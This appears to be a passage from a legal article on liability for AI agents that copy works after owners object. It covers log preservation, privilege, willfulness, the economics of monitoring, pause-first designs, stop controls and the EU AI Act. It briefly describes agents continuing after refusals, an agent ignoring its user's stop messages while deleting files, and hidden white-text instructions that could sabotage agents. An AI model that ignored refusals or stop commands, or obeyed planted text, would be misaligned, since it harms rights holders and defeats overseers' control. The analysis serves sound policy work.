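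Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies only when a party loses electronic records it should have kept, because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the records, not just that it was grossly careless, before telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable or deciding the case against that party.

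Suppose the deployer's system deletes log entries after 30 days, so the record of the agent reading the refusal on day 1 disappears on day 31. If the day 3 email threatened a lawsuit, the deployer should have suspended the deletion. If the email only asked the deployer to stop, the deployer can argue that it didn't yet expect a lawsuit. Either way, the photographer has no remedy under the rule if the developer has a copy. If no copy survives, the court might let her tell the jury about the loss, but she would get the presumption only by proving that somebody let the deletion continue to hurt her case.

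An agent might delete its own log while clearing disk space, without any person deciding that it should. If the deployer failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, a judge could order measures to repair the harm. But the harsher penalties require intent, so the photographer would again have to show that a person had it.

*The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI shows how hard it is to preserve logs when a developer serves millions of people. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after a user deleted them. The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but Judge Sidney Stein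 upheld it in June.

The general duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after Wang approved the parties' agreement. The parties then fought over access to the logs, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026. A photographer who wants one customer's records for 20 days would be asking for far less, so the privacy objection would be weaker. But she would have to ask quickly, because the developer may delete the records on its ordinary schedule before she learns which customer was copying.

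Sometimes the record never existed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback. As a result, nobody could find the flagged exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. Rule 37(e) covers only records that a party lost, so it doesn't apply to records it never made. The reason a record is missing can still be evidence. Switching off a log by accident suggests carelessness at most, but a manager's message asking engineers to stop recording refusals would be close to proof of willful blindness.

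### Privilege

A deployer that receives a serious warning will probably call a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The deployer can withhold its lawyer's memo about the agent's log, but attaching the log to the memo doesn't make the log privileged.

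A deployer can try to prove good faith by saying that a lawyer approved the copying, but it then generally gives up privilege for communications on that subject, including any in which the lawyer expressed doubts. Section 298 of the Patent Act prevents a patent owner from using the absence of a lawyer's opinion to prove willfulness. Copyright law has no matching provision, so a deployer that stays silent about legal advice may face more risk in a copyright case.

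Employees may also discuss a warning with a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal trial judge in New York refused to protect material about the case that a criminal defendant had prepared with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, and no lawyer had told the defendant to use it. If the deployer's employee pasted the photographer's email into a chatbot and asked "can we ignore this?", the jury could see that question.

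### The records for the photograph example

The photographer should ask for the agent's log and for records that connect her refusal to particular people. Most of these records would come from the deployer, but the developer may hold the only complete copy of some.

| Record | What it could establish | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the system prompt, with authors and times | Whether anyone told the agent to ignore refusals, and whether anyone changed its orders after an objection | The author's reason for an ambiguous instruction |
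| The full text the model received before each copy | Whether the day 1 refusal was still in the prompt | How much effect it had by then |
| The agent's written reasoning, in full if the developer has it | Which entries a search could have found | Why the agent continued |
| A list of who opened or searched the log, and when | Whether a person saw the refusal before day 14 | Whether that person understood it |
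| The general inbox's records for the day 3 email | Whether anyone opened or forwarded it | What the reader knew about the agent |
| The developer's file on the day 10 letter | Whether it identified the customer or passed on the objection | Anything the deployer knew independently |
| The exact alert, how long it was on the screen, and how the employee handled others | Whether the employee probably read it on day 14 | The employee's reason for dismissing it |
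| Staff messages from days 14 to 20 | Whether anyone discussed leaving the agent on | Conversations in person |
| Deletion settings and any order to suspend them | Whether missing records disappeared by routine or by choice | The contents of the missing records |

The list of who opened the log is easy to overlook, but it could be worth more than all of the agent's reasoning. If the photographer's first proof of knowledge is the day 14 alert, her maximum award is $52.8 million. If the list shows that an engineer who supervised the agent opened the day 1 entry on day 2, and the engineer admits reading the refusal, the 720 copies from day 3 onwards could count as willful, which would raise the maximum to $110.4 million.

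## How these rules affect agent design and monitoring

In the photograph example, the most a court could award against the deployer depends on what an engineer does after opening the agent's log on day 2 and reading the owner's refusal. If the engineer stops the agent that evening, it will have made 80 copies, and the maximum without a finding of willfulness is $2.4 million. If the engineer does nothing, the maximum is $110.4 million, about twice what it would be if nobody at the deployer had known before the alert on day 14. A cautious lawyer who doubted that the engineers would act quickly might therefore tell them not to read the log.

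Monitoring an agent can prevent harm, but it also gives the company knowledge that makes any remaining harm more expensive. Whether monitoring is worth the money depends on how often it prevents harm and how courts treat companies that don't monitor.

### When monitoring pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Let p be the chance that a deployer's agent commits a violation in a given year, and D the ordinary damages for it. If a court finds the violation willful, it multiplies the damages by m. Monitoring costs c a year and stops a share s of violations before they do any harm. The model assumes that courts treat every violation the monitoring fails to stop as willful, because the company saw it and let it happen. A company that doesn't monitor pays ordinary damages unless a court finds it willfully blind, which happens with probability b. Monitoring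 is then the cheaper choice when

c + mpD(1 − s) < pD(1 + (m − 1)b)

The left side is what a company expects to pay in a year if it monitors, and the right side is what it expects to pay if it doesn't. Suppose p is 0.2, D is $1 million, c is $20,000 and m is 3, the limit in patent law. If courts never find willful blindness (b = 0), a company without monitoring expects to pay $200,000 a year. A company with monitoring expects to pay $20,000 plus $600,000 times the share of violations it fails to stop, so monitoring saves money only if it stops more than 70% of them. If b is 0.5, a company without monitoring expects to pay $400,000 a year, and monitoring saves money if it stops more than about 37% of violations.

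| Assumption | Share of violations that monitoring must stop |
|---|---|
| Courts never find willful blindness (b = 0) | 70% |
| Courts find it half the time (b = 0.5) | About 37% |
| b = 0, but willfulness multiplies damages by 5, as copyright's maximum awards do | 82% |
| b = 0, but courts find only 20% of the missed violations willful | About 36% |
| Courts never increase damages for anyone | 10% |

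The problem arises when monitoring would stop between 10% and 70% of violations. Suppose ordinary damages equal the harm to victims, and monitoring would stop half of all violations. It would prevent $100,000 of harm a year for $20,000, but it would raise the company's expected costs from $200,000 to $320,000. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore not buy it. Hamdani and Klement make a similar argument about corporate crime, that harsh penalties on a whole firm might discourage professional firms from monitoring for misconduct.

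The assumption about missed violations is harsh, because a company that notices a problem and responds sensibly may avoid a finding of willfulness even if it responds too late, as Zillow did. The fourth row of the table shows how much difference that makes. The model also treats a violation as a single event, but the photograph agent adds 40 copies a day, so even a late stop prevents further copies.

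Other omissions make monitoring look better than it is. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes measures that make wrongdoing harder from "policing measures", which make punishment more likely. An agent's log is partly a policing measure, because it helps a copyright owner prove that the copying happened. The model also leaves out false alarms, legal fees, settlements and damage to a company's reputation. It ignores ordinary business reasons for monitoring too, such as finding out that the agent has been collecting the wrong pictures.

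Finally, the company's own conduct affects b. A manager who writes "don't open the logs, we could be liable" makes a finding of willful blindness much more likely.

### What happened when lawyers told engineers not to read patents

Patent law has had this problem for decades. When Lemley and Tangri (2003) wrote *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game*, a company that learned of a patent in effect had to obtain a lawyer's written opinion and later disclose it in court. A patent owner could trigger this requirement with a letter that didn't threaten a lawsuit. Lemley and Tangri argued that these rules discouraged engineers from reading competitors' patents, although one purpose of patents is to publish technical knowledge.

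Many engineers did receive that advice. In a later survey by the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, 37% of researchers in electronics and software said someone had instructed them not to read patents. Worries about willful infringement were lower in biotechnology and chemistry. The figure shows that the legal incentive had reached the people doing the technical work, but not how many of them followed the instruction.

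The advice may not have been very good. In *An Empirical Study*, Sandrik (2021) examined 260 decisions from 2010 to 2020 in which trial courts finally resolved whether patent infringement was willful. Only 110 reached the stage where a judge decides whether to increase damages. Judges increased them in 70 and tripled them in 16. Reading patents, searching for them or answering a warning letter didn't by itself lead to higher damages.

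The defendant's behavior mattered more. Judges increased damages in all 20 cases where they found a motive to harm the patent owner, and in 49 of the 56 where they found copying. They refused to increase them in all six cases where they found good faith. In one case, the judge did not increase damages even though a jury had found willful infringement. The company had obtained 70 pages of lawyers' opinions, as it normally did before launching a product.

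There are only six cases, and a judge who has decided against an increase has an obvious reason to describe the defendant as acting in good faith. The perfect record may therefore partly reflect how judges explain their decisions. The figures also leave out settlements, where the threat of triple damages may have most of its effect. Sandrik concedes that ignorance still has one practical advantage, because the patent owner must prove willfulness and a company that read nothing leaves little evidence.

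Courts have not settled how risky deliberate ignorance is. In *Motiva v. HTC* (2019), Motiva alleged that the electronics maker HTC told its employees not to review other companies' patents. Judge Rodney Gilstrap held that this plausibly alleged willful blindness and let the claim continue. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Willful Blindness* contrasts that ruling with *TC Technology v. Sprint*, decided the same year, in which the court found that ignoring emails offering patents was not willful blindness.

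The two rulings are easier to reconcile under *Global-Tech*, which requires deliberate action to avoid learning a fact. An instruction not to read is a deliberate action, while leaving emails unanswered may be neglect. For a deployer, this suggests that b is low if employees merely neglect to check the agent's log and much higher if a manager forbids them to check it. A company with no monitoring and no written policy on it may therefore be in a better legal position than it deserves.

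The case for monitoring is stronger for agents than for patents. Finding a relevant patent can mean searching an enormous number of technical documents, and even experts may disagree about what a patent covers. A refusal on a web page is often one plain sentence, which software can easily find in a log. An engineer who avoids reading patents may also never come across the relevant one. If an agent has logged a refusal, however, it is already in the deployer's records, and the deployer will learn of it at the latest when someone's lawyer requests them.

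Scholars have proposed opposite changes to the patent rules. Lemley and Tangri would judge willfulness by what a company knew when it adopted a technology, so an independent inventor who later learned of a patent could never infringe willfully. That would remove the penalty for reading patents. Applied to agents, it would also protect a deployer that launched its agent in good faith and then ignored every warning. Karshtedt (2018), in *Enhancing Patent Damages*, would let courts increase damages for a reckless failure to search for patents. This would raise b, and it seems better suited to agents because their logs are easy to search.

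### Developers' incentives after *Cox*

After *Cox*, knowledge alone doesn't make a developer liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement. Learning about infringement is therefore less risky for the developer, but it also has less reason to monitor. If it isn't liable whether or not it reads complaints, damages drop out of both sides of the model's inequality, and the cheapest choice is not to spend the $20,000 on monitoring.

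Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026) nevertheless predicts that most providers will keep following the DMCA's takedown rules. Those rules also protect against direct infringement claims, and a provider that follows them is more likely to get a lawsuit dismissed early, which can save a great deal in legal costs. This is a law firm's forecast and doesn't establish what providers have done since March 2026. The more visible reaction so far has come from copyright owners, some of whom have dropped claims against AI companies.

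The forecast is plausible for developers that store their agents' files, since they have the most to gain from the DMCA's protection. It is less convincing for a developer whose agent saves everything on the customer's computer. That developer may still want a complaints system, because Cox's warnings and suspensions helped its defense, but a fairly weak system might be enough.

### Identifying the agent and receiving complaints

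An agent can identify itself in each request to a website, ideally with the deployer's name and a contact address. The website's owner can then block that agent without blocking human visitors. This helps the deployer prevent unwanted access with very little effort, because the website does the blocking.

Labeling an agent has mixed legal effects. An agent that identifies itself will attract more objections, and each one can give the company notice. Under *Power Ventures*, an objection may also withdraw permission to enter. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser gets fewer warnings until somebody notices it. But if a company keeps disguising its agent after an owner has asked for a label, as Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing, that is good evidence that the company knew of the objection. For now, a label's main legal benefit is helping a company show good faith.

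Publishing an address for complaints can also either help or hurt a deployer. By analogy with the commercial notice rule, a message sent there can count as received even if nobody opens it, so an unread address is possibly worse than none. Most deployers of agents have no duty to provide a contact for complaints, but a host that wants the DMCA's protection must register one for copyright notices, and the Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to provide a way to request removal.

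Without an address for complaints, the photographer would write to the general inbox, the developer or a court. The deployer might then cite *Sprint* and argue that it merely neglected some stray emails. That argument would be much weaker if the company had advertised an address for complaints and ignored what arrived there. A form that asks for the website, the work and proof of ownership makes complaints easier to sort and more specific. Specific complaints are also better evidence against a deployer that ignores them.

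### Passing a warning to a person

When an agent reads a refusal, the deployer can have it alert an employee. This gives the company the best chance to respond, but once an employee understands the alert, the company has actual knowledge. If the agent keeps copying while it waits for a response, every hour of delay adds copies that a court could find were made willfully.

A safer design first pauses work on the affected website, then asks a person whether to resume. In the photograph example, a pause at the end of day 1 would limit the agent to 40 copies and the maximum award to $1.2 million. If the agent sent an alert that day without pausing, and an employee read it and did nothing, the maximum would be $115.2 million. Pausing first also keeps an employee's vacation from becoming expensive, because the agent copies nothing more from the website until someone answers.

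The pause also changes the evidence, because an employee has to decide to restart the copying and the deployer can require a written reason. "Invoice 212 covers these pictures" would support a defense of honest belief under *SuperValu*'s approach, provided the invoice does appear to cover them. "Need 200 more by Friday" would help the photographer prove willfulness. A company that expects its staff to write the second kind of reason may prefer an agent that never asks, but an email stating that preference is itself evidence of willful blindness.

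### Memory, stop controls and logs

A deployer shouldn't rely on the model to remember a refusal, since even a direct reminder soon lost much of its effect in Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident. The deployer can keep a list of refusals outside the model and have the harness reject any request to a listed site, whichever agent or subagent makes it. This wouldn't stop an agent from getting the same photographs from another website, but it would block the most obvious way of repeating the violation.

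While the list of refusals works, it is good evidence of care. It also shows which refusals the deployer's systems had recorded, so an employee who deletes an entry to finish a job comes close to proving the owner's case. Leaving out the list doesn't avoid this problem, because the company can't plead ignorance of a refusal that an employee learned about last week, even if its software has since started a new session.

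A stop control is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the model either. Summer Yue's messages didn't stop her agent, but shutting down the harness or canceling the agent's login credentials would have ended the deletions regardless of how the model responded. Alston & Bird recommends that legal, security and engineering staff rehearse their response to an agent that exceeds its authority. A rehearsal would also test the stop control before anyone needs it.

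Stop controls carry little legal risk for a deployer, and operating an agent without one could look reckless. A developer's remote stop control, however, can help a copyright owner prove vicarious liability, which requires the right and practical ability to stop the infringement. A developer that hosts the agent already has that ability, so it loses nothing by adding a better stop control. But if the agent runs on customers' own computers, the developer may have no practical control until it builds a way to stop the agent remotely. The rule gives that developer a reason not to build one, although the copyright owner would still have to prove a direct financial benefit.

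Current American law does little to discourage short log retention, since Rule 37(e) doesn't penalize routine deletion before a company should expect a lawsuit. But early deletion destroys evidence that could help a careful deployer. Alston & Bird advises companies to keep records of permissions, prompts, approvals and security alerts because these records may show what the company intended and which safeguards it used.

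A deployer could delete routine entries after 30 days but keep each refusal, along with what its agent and staff did about it, for three years, the usual time limit for a federal copyright claim. The file would be small and contain little private information. It would also be the first thing an opposing lawyer requested, so it would appeal most to companies that usually respond well to refusals.

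### False and abusive warnings

All these designs assume that a warning deserves a response, but many warnings won't. A competitor may claim to own pictures that it doesn't. A shop with high prices may object to an agent that compares prices, even if the comparison is lawful. Anyone can put "AI agents must stop work immediately" on a web page in white text that human visitors never see, and an agent that obeyed every such line would be easy to sabotage.

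Obeying objections can cost more than monitoring. Suppose the deployer in the model receives 50 objections a year, five of them genuine, and stopping the whole agent for a day costs $2,000. Stopping it for every objection then costs $100,000 a year and, if b is zero, raises the share of violations that monitoring must stop from 70% to about 87%. If the deployer instead pauses work only on the website concerned, at perhaps $100 each time, the total is $5,000 and the required share is about 71%. Narrow pauses are therefore worth some engineering effort.

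Pausing an agent can also hurt people outside the company. Staff who run an agent like the hospital's blood-ordering one should check an objection before they switch anything off. The law of recklessness allows this, and also allows rejecting a warning honestly and reasonably after looking into it.

Section 512 of the DMCA gives the target of a takedown notice some protection. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for the resulting damages, and the user who posted the material can send a counter-notice. The service then generally restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A deployer has no comparable procedure if the developer shuts off its agent after a false complaint. After *Cox*, the developer may have little legal need to obey the complaint, but it may also have little reason to defend a customer who pays $20 a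 month.

### A safe harbor for a prompt response

Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for knowing about violations by protecting companies that act on what they know. Under one possible rule, a deployer that paused the relevant work within 24 hours of a specific warning, preserved its logs and answered the complaint would owe ordinary damages for what the agent had already done, but no increase for willfulness. In the model, monitoring would then save the deployer money if it stopped more than 10% of violations, even if courts never found willful blindness. In the photograph example, a deployer that read the day 3 email and paused the agent at the end of day 4 would owe at most $4.8 million for 160 copies.

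This protection is narrower than the DMCA's, which can spare a host from damages altogether. The photographer would still receive compensation, and a deployer that restarted the agent without a good reason would lose the protection. But choosing the deadline would be difficult. An agent that copies 40 pictures a day does limited harm in 24 hours, but a trading agent could place thousands of orders in that time. A deadline measured from the warning also doesn't help victims who never learn that they have reason to complain.

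Some proposals would go further and excuse companies whose systems meet an approved standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns against giving blanket immunity in exchange for certification. It also describes how, in cyber insurance, companies that fear liability can bury investigators' findings after an incident to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which keeps others from learning from them. The paper favors disclosure duties and an anonymous database of incidents. But disclosure can also give plaintiffs evidence, as when LASST drew heavily on OpenAI's own technical report in suing the company.

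Lawmakers could also let companies keep internal reviews out of court. Arlen and Kraakman report that by the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had given companies some form of privilege for environmental audits. They thought such privileges failed to create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A privilege for reviews of agents' logs would be particularly harmful, because the photographer's best evidence of willfulness may be the list of who opened the log and what they wrote to each other afterwards.

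### Duties to keep logs

A company can't reduce its exposure by keeping no records if a statute requires them. The EU's AI Act requires records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used to screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the companies that supply and deploy them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

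The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they will start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to specify how companies can comply.

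An agent that collects photographs probably won't be high-risk, so the logging duty wouldn't help this photographer. Even where the duty applies, six months may be too short for an owner who discovers the copying a year later. The Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a company that owed both duties would have trouble explaining why nobody had looked at months of logs.

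### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers, which would require their products to have four features:

- The agent describes any high-risk act and gets confirmation before doing it.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when a person may rely on its advice.
- It checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
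- The developer or deployer keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The standard's main attraction is that a court can check for these features without understanding how the model works. Some are already in use. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask for approval before they run certain commands, but Yao points out that these checks address technical risks, so a large payment or a damaging publication may not trigger them. A single permission screen at the start is of little use for an agent that runs for weeks.

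The first feature fits the photograph agent fairly well if a refusal triggers the request for confirmation. It works badly if every copy triggers one, because an employee who faces 40 requests a day will soon approve them all without reading them. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmations and that nobody has yet tested whether the standard improves behavior. A user who knowingly chose a more autonomous mode would bear more responsibility, but that choice wouldn't excuse a developer whose product let the agent take legally serious steps with no further check.

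Yao's treatment of missing logs would change companies' incentives most. If a company controlled the logging and its records were incomplete, a court could infer that the missing entries were unfavorable or make the company disprove fault. A company would therefore gain much less by recording nothing than it would under Rule 37(e), which is much narrower. But Yao's standard mainly concerns negligence and defective design, so failing it wouldn't by itself make a violation willful.

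### Strict liability and reduced penalties

Strict liability would make the deployer pay for its agent's violations regardless of what it knew or did. Civil copyright law already works this way for ordinary damages, so the disincentive to monitor comes from the increase in damages for willfulness. If lawmakers abolished that increase, knowing about a violation would no longer raise the damages, and the model's threshold would fall to 10%. But a deployer that valued the pictures highly enough could then copy them on purpose and treat the damages as a price. Lemley and Tangri considered abolishing willfulness in patent law but rejected the idea because they feared that ordinary damages alone would deter too little infringement.

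Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would also weaken the reward for ignorance, since a company would gain nothing by avoiding knowledge of what its agents do. A careful company could then escape liability entirely where the law now requires intent. Arlen and Kraakman explain that such rules lead a company to do too much of an activity because it doesn't bear the full cost. A deployer with excellent monitoring might run 10,000 agents and leave other people to bear the losses from occasional failures.

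For most situations, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a rule that combines high penalties with reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that did all three would owe the harm divided by the chance of detection. If authorities detect half of all violations, for example, a company caught causing $1 million of harm would pay $2 million, so that over time it would bear the full cost of the harm it causes. Arlen and Kraakman were writing about human employees, but their reasoning also applies to AI agents that a company can supervise only imperfectly.

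In a simplified version of this rule in the model, a company without reasonable monitoring always pays triple damages and a company with it pays ordinary damages. The first expects to pay $600,000 a year. The second expects to pay at most $220,000, including the cost of monitoring, even if the monitoring never stops a violation. Companies would have a strong financial reason to monitor, but some would buy the cheapest system that qualified. A court would therefore have to ask how often the system had actually stopped an agent, and how quickly, as well as whether the company had one.
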